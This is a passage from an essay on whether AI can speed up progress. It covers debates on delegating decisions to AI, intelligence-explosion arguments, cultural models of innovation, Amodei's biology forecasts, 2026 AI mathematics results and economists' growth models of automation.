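The case for delegating decisions to AI rests on the harm that worse decisions do. Suppose mistakes by an ambulance service's human dispatchers cause 300 deaths a year and an AI's mistakes would cause 100. Keeping people in charge would then mean 200 more deaths a year. Having a person check every decision may not help, because people also overrule good advice, as the clinicians in Kenya did. Human officials can also be corrupt, tired or biased, so a well-tested system might treat people more fairly. Passengers already leave the flying to pilots without feeling less free, and a society that chooses to delegate, and can reverse that choice, is still governing itself.

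Defenders of human authority can accept all of this about ambulances, because everyone wants fewer deaths and anyone can count them. But when a town has to choose between a park and cheaper housing, its residents disagree about what to count, and being better at reaching goals doesn't give anyone the right to choose them. People also need to be able to correct mistakes. Voters can remove a bad government, but a system that ran the courts, the police and the payment network might be very hard to remove, and a flaw in its objective could last for generations. Amodei, making a related comparison with autocracy, argued that quicker decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that people may stop understanding finance, politics and science, and a formal right to overrule the machines would then be of little use.

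Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task helps with single decisions but is harder to apply to thousands of them. Approving a loan, ranking patients for treatment and choosing which tax returns to audit are all tasks. If AI did all of these, it would make many of the decisions that governments and banks now make, without anyone having voted to hand them over.

People can keep control by choosing a rule and letting a machine apply it. In the early 2000s, critics of the American system for allocating donated kidneys asked whether it was unfair to the elderly and gave enough weight to urgency. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* how patients, doctors and advocates argued over a replacement and settled on a formula that weighs ten factors. Patients and doctors widely praised the result, but the process took 20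 years. If an AI mediator had helped them agree in two years, patients would have had the new formula 18 years sooner.

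## Whether more intelligence means faster progress: Amodei's forecast and the mathematics of 2026

The American kidney formula took 20 years because people had to agree on it, whereas a new drug takes years because somebody has to think of it and then show that it works in patients. Many AI researchers expect superintelligence to make such discoveries come much faster. They reason that intelligence gave people science and technology, so more intelligence should bring more of both. Some anthropologists explain human progress differently. Mathematics has provided some evidence on this question since the summer of 2026, when machines began to outdo experts at research.

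### From brains to machines

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People developed farming, writing and vaccines, and chimpanzees did not, because people are more intelligent.
2. The difference in brains is fairly small. A human brain has about three times the volume of a chimpanzee's and the same kinds of cells, and the two species had a common ancestor some six or seven million years ago.
3. The human brain is unlikely to be the best possible one. It has to run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, and its signals travel far more slowly than those in a computer.
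4. Machines can therefore become much more intelligent than people.
5. Since a small difference in brains once had such large effects, much more intelligent machines would speed up progress enormously.

Such machines could also design better machines, as I. J. Good argued in 1965. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, examined this loop in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), asking how much more intelligent a mind becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. Part of his evidence was human evolution. Natural selection, which has no foresight, turned an ape's brain into a human one in a few million years, and Yudkowsky saw no sign that each improvement had been much harder than the one before.

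The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question into a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists further improvement. Suppose AI does all the design work, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence. The outcome then depends on how recalcitrance changes, which the formula doesn't specify. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If it doubles whenever intelligence does, the two cancel out and intelligence rises by the same amount every year, without an explosion.

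The AI researcher François Chollet expects diminishing returns from increasing intelligence. In posts quoted by Asia Times, he conjectured that intelligence has an upper limit, and compared improving it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower. But he accepted that machines have other advantages, such as speed.

People have had brains of roughly modern size for about 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. For most of that time, human intelligence produced very little technological progress, which also complicates the first step.

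### Learning from other people

The anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich use culture to explain the delay. On their account, people succeed mainly by copying one another and improving a little on what they copy. Henrich illustrates this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) with the explorers Burke and Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate cakes made from a fern called nardoo, which slowly poisons anyone who prepares it wrongly. The explorers knew that nardoo was food but didn't know how to prepare it, and both died. They were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they lacked a recipe that had taken generations to develop.

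Henrich turned the idea into a model in 2004. In each generation, everybody tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people get lucky and do better. From one generation to the next, the skill of the best person changes on average by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α measures how much a typical copy loses, and β measures how much copies vary. Skill grows only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, the group needs at least 616 learners. If the craft is harder to copy and α is nine times β, it needs about 4,550. In a smaller group, people gradually forget the craft.

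Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians apparently stopped making bone tools after rising seas cut them off from the mainland. Other anthropologists dispute both the evidence and the explanation. Michelle Kline and Boyd found better support for the model in 2010, when they compared Pacific islands and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools.

If progress depends on large, connected populations, a single brilliant machine might achieve as little as a single brilliant explorer. The usual reply is that AI systems have culture too, and in some ways a better one. They begin by learning from much of what people have written. A program can also copy a skill exactly, which makes α zero, so skill can grow with even one learner. A discovery by one copy can reach a million others within seconds.

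That reply is strong but incomplete. Identical copies tend to try the same things, which makes β small, and teams of AI agents often repeat one another's work. A million copies may therefore bring less variety than a million people. They also can't learn a recipe that nobody has recorded, such as the one for nardoo. The cultural account is compatible with very fast progress by AI, but on that account progress depends as much on how many machines there are, how varied they are and how well they share what they find as on how clever each one is.

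### More researchers for the same growth

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that it takes more and more research to keep growth going. Research productivity here means growth divided by research effort. In the United States, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen to a forty-first of its former level. Growth is therefore 23/41 of what it was, or 44 per cent lower. One might have expected it to rise, because the world has far more scientists than it had a century ago, and they have better tools and communication.

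Individual industries show the same trend. Chip makers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the whole economy, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double that often to keep growth steady.

Percentage growth is the right measure of ideas when the question is how fast living standards rise. One may object that it overlooks how much more today's engineers achieve in absolute terms, since doubling a modern chip means adding tens of billions of transistors, compared with a few thousand for an early one.

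AI could supply the extra researchers. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and programs cut the computing cost of a given piece of AI work to a quarter each year, and they consider this conservative. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. A company with a fixed budget could double its AI research every six months, which is 26 times as often as Bloom and his co-authors estimate is necessary. Economists use growth models to study whether such a rise in effort can outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. But the comparison covers only research that computers can do, and cutting the computing cost to a quarter doesn't let a company build four times as many laboratories. Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to slow growth eventually, producing an S-shaped curve, but they don't know when.

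### Fifty years of biology in five

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive tried to work out how much such obstacles would matter (Amodei, 2024). The essay describes what could happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, if everything goes right. Powerful AI here means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for weeks and direct laboratory equipment. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which resembles Henrich's large, connected population more than Good's single machine.

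Amodei borrows his method from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. In the same way, he asks how much a task would gain from more intelligence, and what would run short instead. He lists five such limits:

- The outside world is slow. Cells grow at their own speed, and one experiment often has to finish before the next can begin.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
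- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how much computing fits on a chip.

Amodei expects that greater intelligence will eventually make it possible to get around most of these limits. For instance, researchers might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. But he thinks the limits will hold AI back at first, so he disagrees with Good about the intelligence explosion. He writes in a footnote that AI will probably build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because other things will become scarce.

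Amodei is most confident about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. His examples include CRISPR, a method for editing genes, and the mRNA technique behind some Covid vaccines. He gives several reasons to think cleverer scientists would find such tools sooner. The same few people often make several of the discoveries. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, which bacteria use to defend themselves, for some 25 years before they turned it into an editing tool. Many also began as small projects that few people believed in. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could also work on many at once.

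He concludes from this that powerful AI could make the discoveries at least ten times as fast and achieve 50–100 years of biological progress in 5–10 years. He doubts that anyone could fit a century of progress into a single year, because some experiments have to follow others.

The reasons are suggestive but not decisive. Scientists who make one great discovery get better laboratories and more money, which would also help them make a second. And a discovery looks overdue only once people know which of many neglected observations mattered.

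Some of Amodei's more specific forecasts go beyond his own method. He writes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year, which puts this century on course to eliminate most cancer, and he thinks a reduction of 95 per cent is possible. At that rate, death rates would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in 100, and a 95 per cent fall would take 148 years. He also expects lifespans to double to 150, partly because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century. As he acknowledges, that rise came mostly from saving children, so it is weak evidence that 80-year-olds can live to 150.

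### Slow cells and cheap ideas

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty shares Amodei's hopes but thinks he pays too little attention to laboratory work. Inserting a piece of DNA into cells, a step in nearly every experiment in molecular biology, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. An AI system may design a better protein in a second, but if it needs 20 rounds of testing and each takes a week, the work still takes 20 weeks.

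An AI could test many designs at once, but the cost of DNA would limit how many. Making DNA costs about ten cents per letter of genetic code, and a protein with 1,000 building blocks needs 3,000 letters, so the DNA for 1,000 such designs would cost about $300,000. The price fell 200-fold between 2000 and 2020 but has not fallen since.

Biologists also lack much of the knowledge that an AI system would need to skip experiments. McCarty points out that they don't know what hundreds of genes do in *E. coli*, the bacterium they have studied most. When researchers removed an important gene from mice, 40 per cent of the animals died soon after birth, and the rest seemed normal. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium without trying it.

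Automated laboratories would help, although experiments fail for reasons that are hard to anticipate. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose team spent six months finding out that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining its results. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an oily film that no protocol mentions. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026), a mathematician who has spent years talking to biologists, compares their feeling for how to set up an experiment to witchcraft.

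Amodei would answer that he already counts on AI to do this kind of work. He describes a virtual biologist that runs experiments and invents new methods, not a program that analyses other people's data. McCarty gives reasons to think Amodei is right about where AI should start. Many routine experiments would be shorter if researchers replaced *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes, with *Vibrio natriegens*, which divides every 9.4. Even a 10 per cent improvement in a method that half a million American researchers rely on would save millions of hours a year. They disagree about how soon a cleverer biologist could get rid of the waiting, and neither has measured that.

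### Medicine two years later

Amodei's forecast covers the years after powerful AI arrives, which he thought could be as early as 2026. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, uses the same definition of powerful AI. AI systems now meet the part of that definition about proving unsolved theorems. They don't clearly meet the rest, since those that companies have tested in public still have trouble with long, varied jobs such as running a shop. Even if powerful AI did arrive in October 2026, two months at ten times the usual speed would amount to 20 months of progress, most of it still in laboratories, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

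AlphaFold produced a huge gain in one step of biological research, but so far medicine has not seen a comparable gain. By 2022 AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as laboratories had worked out in half a century. The US Food and Drug Administration approved between 37 and 55 new drugs a year from 2020 to 2024, with no clear upward trend. A drug takes about a decade to develop, so any large effect of AlphaFold on approvals would come later.

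Rentosertib, a drug for a deadly lung disease, took longer to test than to design. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, and had a candidate drug in about 18 months. The results of a trial with 71 patients came out about four years later, in 2025. Patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while patients on a placebo lost about 20. This is encouraging, but the trial was small and mainly tested safety, and drugs normally need much larger trials before approval.

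The evidence on diagnosis is similar. Microsoft's system beat doctors easily on written cases, but the language model in Kenyan clinics did not clearly improve patients' recovery.

Amodei has a good argument that trials could become faster. Many are slow because the drugs barely work, and small effects take more patients to detect. Suppose 20 per cent of patients die without treatment. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit of a drug that cuts this to 18 per cent, researchers need about 6,000 patients in each group. If the drug cuts it to 10 per cent, about 200 are enough. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been possible.

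A powerful drug doesn't make its side effects easier to find, though. If the drug kills one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such death. If the harm takes five years to appear, they have to wait five years unless they find an early sign of it. Amodei makes the same point about anti-ageing drugs, for which researchers would need a reliable measure of biological age that changes within months.

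### Lower confidence about economies and governments

Outside science, Amodei is more cautious. He expects perhaps half of the health benefits to reach even the poorest countries within 5–10 years. He is less sure about their economies, where corruption, politics and complexity limit what good advice can do. He doubts that AI could solve the socialist calculation problem, and thinks governments shouldn't hand over economic policy to it even if it could. He compares an economy to a chaotic system that people have to manage mostly in a decentralised way. In a footnote, he reports the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's objection that companies such as Walmart may already know more about consumers than any decentralised process could. Brynjolfsson's model of central control appeared a year later.

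His "dream scenario" is growth of 20 per cent a year in developing countries, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. The first half at least has a precedent, since several East Asian economies grew by about 10 per cent a year for long periods under human planners. He writes that this would raise sub-Saharan Africa's GDP per person from about $2,000 to China's present level (around $13,000) in 5–10 years. At 20 per cent a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and about $12,400 after ten, or about $9,700 after ten if the population keeps growing by 2.5 per cent a year. Reaching China's present level would therefore take somewhat more than ten years, even in the dream scenario.

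Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI by itself to promote peace and democracy. Unlike the malaria parasite, an opponent in a conflict also has AI, so better planning by one side may just cancel out better planning by the other. Amodei also worries that surveillance and propaganda will favour dictators.

### Mathematics as a test

If intelligence is the main limit on progress in any field, it should be in mathematics. Mathematicians need no cell cultures, volunteers or building permits. Their definitions are complete, and a computer can check a proof written in Lean.

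In June 2026 the best AI model solved six or seven of ten research problems in a test called First Proof, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). At the end of July OpenAI published ten results on problems that had gone at least a decade without progress, and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

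OpenAI did give such a figure for its much larger release of 6 October. Its model tried about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. They estimate very roughly that each result used between $100 and $1,000 of computing. The model made almost 11 attempts per result, so if failures cost as much as successes, OpenAI spent between $1,100 and $11,000 on each result. That is still less than a mathematician's salary for a few months.

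In *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, Häggström (2026) counts 722 papers in the release. Some solve problems he had worked on without success in the 1990s and early 2000s.

OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems itself. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) used a more independent list, the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of them in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. That pace is 16 times the previous one-year record of four and almost 70 times the earlier average. The list includes the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models.

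Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This suggests that AI is not mainly good at finding counterexamples. One might expect it to be, since a single case can disprove a general claim and computers are good at searching.

The pace can't last on this list, because the 68 problems left would be solved in little more than a year. They may also be the hardest, and a new kind of tool usually clears the backlog of problems it can solve quickly. Even so, the speed-up is larger than the tenfold one Amodei forecasts for biology, and it came within months.

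The results also bear on the dispute about culture. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects comments by mathematicians, including Roman Sauer, whose favourite trick was replacing one kind of geometric object with another. OpenAI's model used the trick, and two papers that grew out of it, to solve two problems that Sauer considers as far apart as possible. The model built on what people had written, as Henrich would expect, but no person had made those connections. Amodei predicts that biology contains hundreds of discoveries that could be made through similar connections.

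Human understanding is now a weak link in mathematics. A mathematician who needed a week to understand each of the 722 papers would take about 14 years to read them all. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for the October results. He expects uses to follow once people understand the new ideas, unless they are happy to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

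### A faster method that doesn't speed up computers

One result from this wave concerns matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training and running an AI model. A matrix is a table of numbers. The product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries, and the ordinary method computes each entry by multiplying n numbers from one matrix with n from the other in pairs, so it takes about n³ multiplications in total.

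In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to share work between the entries. He split each matrix into four blocks and used seven block multiplications instead of eight. Repeating this on smaller and smaller blocks lowers the exponent from 3 to the base-2 logarithm of 7, about 2.81. Researchers spent the next five decades looking for the lowest possible exponent.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Work when n doubles |
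|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ordinary method | 8 times as much |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 7 times |
| 2.371 | Best known method in 2024 | 5.2 times |
| 2.25 | OpenAI, 2026 | 4.8 times |
| 2 | What many researchers expected | 4 times |

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains how OpenAI settled the question. In October, OpenAI published a proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. Several mathematicians soon found their own proofs, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also gives the steps of a method. In November, OpenAI proved that no method can do better. If one could, it could be used repeatedly to shrink the networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until they were smaller than another theorem allows. OpenAI formalised the exponent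 in Lean.

The exponent describes how the work grows for very large matrices, but it leaves out the constant that multiplies the work at every size. Suppose the ordinary method takes 2n³ operations and a new one takes 1,000,000 × n^2.25. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the ordinary method needs 2 trillion operations and the new one needs 1,000 trillion, 500 times as many. The new method needs fewer operations only when n is above about 40 million. One matrix of that size would take up more than 3 million gigabytes, even at two bytes per entry. The real constant may be higher or lower than a million, but methods with very low exponents have usually had enormous constants.

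Counting arithmetic operations also ignores much of the time a real chip takes. Processors often spend longer fetching numbers than multiplying them, and engineers have designed their circuits around the ordinary method, which uses memory in a simple, regular pattern. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, the system that found Google's scheduling rule, improved how Google's chips divide large multiplications into pieces. According to Novikov and colleagues, this made that step 23 per cent faster and cut the time to train Google's Gemini model by 1 per cent. The improvement left the exponent unchanged, but so far it has been more useful for computing than the theorem.

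The theorem does mean that even a superintelligence would need at least 500 million multiplications or divisions to multiply two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, whatever method it used.

### Trials, construction and consent

Proving a theorem is nearly all thinking, so a machine that thinks better can finish the whole job, but in most other fields thinking is only part of the work. Suppose a treatment takes 12 years to develop, with four years of thinking and paperwork, two of laboratory work and six of trials. If AI did the thinking and paperwork instantly, development would still take eight years, making it only 1.5 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would also have to cut the laboratory work and trials to just over a year in total. Amodei thinks about a year is possible for drugs that work extremely well.

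Progress can also speed up without any single treatment arriving much sooner. If AI found ten times as many good candidates and hospitals tested them all at once, ten times as many treatments would come out after eight years. This is the more plausible route to Amodei's forecast, but it requires ten times as many laboratories, trial staff and volunteers. Rare diseases may not have enough patients for that. Better candidates would ease the shortage because they could be tested in smaller trials, for example with 400 people instead of 12,000.

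AI has less room to speed up construction. It might find a cheaper design for a nuclear power station within days, but people would still have to pour the concrete, train the welders and run the first station long enough to trust it. Engineers learn a great deal from building the same thing repeatedly, and each power station takes years to build. Software can help most before the work begins, by simulating the design and catching errors that would otherwise stop construction for months.

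Delays in getting consent are different again, because they sometimes have a purpose. People who live under a flight path have a real interest in how loud the aircraft are, and being cleverer doesn't give an engineer the right to overrule them. This holds even if Amodei is right, as he may be, that regulation or misplaced fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. Suppose a permit takes five years because a form waits on an official's desk for four and residents argue about noise for one. AI could eliminate the four-year wait and still leave residents a year to argue.

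## Growth models and scenarios: from slightly higher output to explosive growth

However fast AI thinks, a new treatment still has to go through laboratory work and trials. Economists use similar reasoning to estimate how much AI could speed up a whole economy, but their estimates differ widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to yearly growth over the next decade. If growth would otherwise be 2 per cent a year, the lowest forecast would make an economy 1 per cent larger after ten years than it would have been without AI, and the highest would make it about 13 times as large.

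Most of the forecasters use similar mathematics. They disagree about how many tasks AI will take over and how soon, how much the remaining tasks will hold back everything else, and whether AI will speed up the research that improves AI.

### What free tasks are worth

Suppose an economy needs many equally important tasks, and L workers divide their time evenly among them. If y is the amount done of each task, economists often calculate total output as

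Y = (average of y^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to

Y = 1 / (average of 1/y)

Google DeepMind's researchers used the same kind of average to combine coding and writing skills. A task that gets little labour has a large 1/y, which lowers total output, and economists call such a task a weak link.

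In suitable units, workers at first do an amount L of every task, and total output is also L. Now suppose AI does a share s of the tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost, so that 1/y is zero for those tasks. If the workers who used to do them stay idle, the others still do L of each remaining task. The average of 1/y falls to (1 − s)/L, and output rises to L/(1 − s). If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, the amount done of each rises to L/(1 − s). The average of 1/y then falls to (1 − s)²/L, and output becomes

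Y = L / (1 − s)²

| Share of tasks that become free | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | 1.23 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Output grows without limit only as s approaches one. With half the tasks free, the economy is four times as large, and extra computing on those tasks cannot make it any larger. The figures in the last column also depend on people being able to change jobs. A hospital with free paperwork still needs people to wash patients and set broken bones, and its former clerks may not be able to do that work.

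If the elasticity σ is 0.3, making half the tasks free multiplies output by 2.7 instead of 4. If σ is one or more, output has no ceiling, because unlimited amounts of some tasks can make up for any shortage of the others.

The formula gives the size of the economy but not how fast it gets there. Making 30 per cent of tasks free roughly doubles output, which adds about 15 per cent a year to growth if it takes five years but only 2.4 per cent if it takes thirty. Economists who agree about weak links can therefore disagree about whether growth will be explosive.

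### Acemoglu's low estimate

AI usually makes a task cheaper without making it free. Economists estimate the effect of small savings with Hulten's theorem, under which productivity rises by the affected share of costs multiplied by the percentage saved. If AI cuts costs by 20 per cent in work that makes up 5 per cent of the economy, productivity rises by 1 per cent.

Daron Acemoglu, the 2024 Nobel laureate in economics, used this method to estimate that AI would raise American productivity by 0.71 per cent over ten years, or about 0.07 per cent a year. Scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek reach growth of 18 per cent a year, about 250 times as much. AI Frontiers puts the difference at 25-fold, but it compares Korinek's annual rate with Acemoglu's ten-year total.

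Acemoglu's estimate is low mainly because he expects AI to affect only about 5 per cent of output. He thinks AI quickly learns "easy" tasks such as transcribing audio, because the steps are straightforward and anyone can check the result. He argues that it can only imitate the average person at "hard" tasks such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers, where success depends on the circumstances and may not be obvious for a long time. As cheap software takes over the easy tasks, workers move into care, teaching and skilled trades, where AI does little to help them.

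Diagnosis no longer looks like a good example of a hard task, since Microsoft's system beat doctors on written cases. But AI has made its most impressive progress in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so Acemoglu's distinction may be sound even if he classes too many tasks as hard. The method's results also depend heavily on its inputs. According to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his.

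### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, show how easily such differences arise. Their paper, from the Anthropic Institute, describes three scenarios for the American economy and doesn't say how likely each one is. For small changes, their model reduces to

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

The 0.6 is the share of income that goes to workers. m is the share of workers' tasks that AI can affect, d is how often people use it for those tasks, and a is the gain on each use, as a natural logarithm.

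| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (m) | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often AI is used for them (d) | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain on each use (a) | – | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| GDP in 2030, above the path without AI | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Yearly growth by 2030 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
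| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 0.7 per cent, almost exactly Acemoglu's figure. In the extreme scenario, each of the three inputs is 2.5 to 3 times as large, but the gain is 20 times as large because the formula multiplies them. GDP, the total value of goods and services, rises by more than productivity because firms also build more machines and data centres.

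In the extreme scenario, the economy would grow more than three times as fast as it did in 1999. Workers as a group would earn about as much as without AI, and nearly all the extra income would go to owners of capital. Pay in office, professional and sales jobs would be 11.5 per cent lower than without AI, and 18 per cent of people from those jobs would be unemployed. Pay in other jobs, such as building and nursing assistance, would be 34 per cent higher, because AI would do none of that work and demand for it would grow. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers of about 9 per cent of GDP would compensate the workers who lose out and still leave everyone else better off on average.

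These results depend on how quickly firms can add capital. If the supply of machines and data centres responds only a third as strongly to higher returns, the extreme scenario raises GDP by 21 per cent instead of 32, and average pay ends up 9 per cent lower than without AI. Pay would fall because workers would lose tasks to machines without getting plenty of cheap machines to work with.

Growth could exceed even the extreme scenario. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so AI affects only mental work. This is the main reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. Research also plays a small part. AI makes the economy larger, which increases spending on research, but this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030. In the model, new ideas don't make AI itself more capable or let it take over more tasks. Korinek and colleagues set AI's progress in advance, so their model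 cannot produce explosive growth.

### When research speeds up research

The standard equation for the production of ideas is

growth of A = ν × R^λ / A^(1 − φ)

where A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research and ν is a constant. The exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent 1 − φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Korinek and colleagues take 3.1 for it from the study by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, and set λ to one.

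With those values, doubling research doubles the growth of technology at first. The advantage then fades, and technology ends up about 25 per cent above where it would otherwise have been. If AI made half of all research tasks free, research would quadruple under the weak-link formula, but technology would eventually be only 56 per cent higher. In a model of AI in separate research fields, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) likewise finds that the gain depends on how many research tasks AI does, how well it does them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit progress.

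The result changes if better technology also produces more research, for example because it makes AI researchers cheaper to run. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in technology leads to r per cent more research. The growth of technology is then proportional to

A^(λr − (1 − φ))

If λr is larger than 1 − φ, growth gets faster as technology improves. With the values above, this happens when r is more than 3.1. If r is 4 and technology takes ten years to double the first time, the next doubling takes 5.4 years and the one after that 2.9. Infinitely many doublings would fit into about 22 years, so technology in the equation becomes infinite at that point, which economists call a singularity. No real economy could become infinite, but growth could become extremely fast before something else limited it. If r is only 2, each doubling takes more than twice as long as the last.

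These figures are averages for the whole economy, and ideas may be easier to find in AI. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, from the research institute Forethought, gives about a 50 per cent chance that AI could keep speeding up its own progress through better software alone, about 65 per cent through better chip designs and about 80 per cent through making more chips. These estimates are judgments, and a chip factory still takes years to build.

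Growth could also take off without any improvement in research. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider machines that can do all production work, including building more machines. Such machines could multiply much faster than human workers can. Natural resources would slow them down but not necessarily stop them. If land and other resources receive 5 per cent of income and machines do everything else, 1 per cent annual growth in technology makes output grow by 20 per cent a year. If machines receive about a third of income, as they do now, output grows by only 1.5 per cent. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would speed up growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, whereas automating research alone might not.

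### The 13 per cent threshold

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two effects: better software and chips make AI researchers more productive, and higher output pays for more research and computing. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

The same economists explain in a column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, that growth would become explosive if AI automated 13 per cent of tasks in every part of the economy. At 8 per cent, the long-run growth rate would double. Automating a task in chip research brings explosive growth closer by about ten times as much as automating one in ordinary production.

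The 13 per cent threshold assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. With that elasticity, doing a thousand times as much work on 13 per cent of the tasks multiplies output by about 2.5, doing a million times as much multiplies it by 6, and output can keep rising without limit. With an elasticity of 0.5, making those tasks completely free multiplies output by only 1.32, because the remaining tasks become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important. They show that growth can still become explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, but the 13 per cent figure doesn't account for bottlenecks.

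Just above the threshold, output may still take many decades to take off. In another simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work elsewhere, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years. This simulation, too, ignores bottlenecks.

Korinek co-wrote both this paper and the Anthropic scenarios, in which research makes little difference by 2030. The results differ because the models include different things, not simply because some people are more optimistic than others.

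### Slow and fast automation with weak links

Jones and Tonetti's model includes both self-reinforcing research and weak links, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. They take computers as evidence that the elasticity is well below one. A chip today has some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would spend a growing share of their income on it. Instead, computing became so cheap that its share of American business income fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, even though businesses used far more of it.

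Jones and Tonetti's history of the American economy since 1950 shows why it matters to automate new tasks. When a firm first replaces a worker with a machine, the two cost about the same, so the firm gains almost nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve at least three percentage points a year faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the old ones, 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. The exact percentage is uncertain because they had to use ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call heroic.

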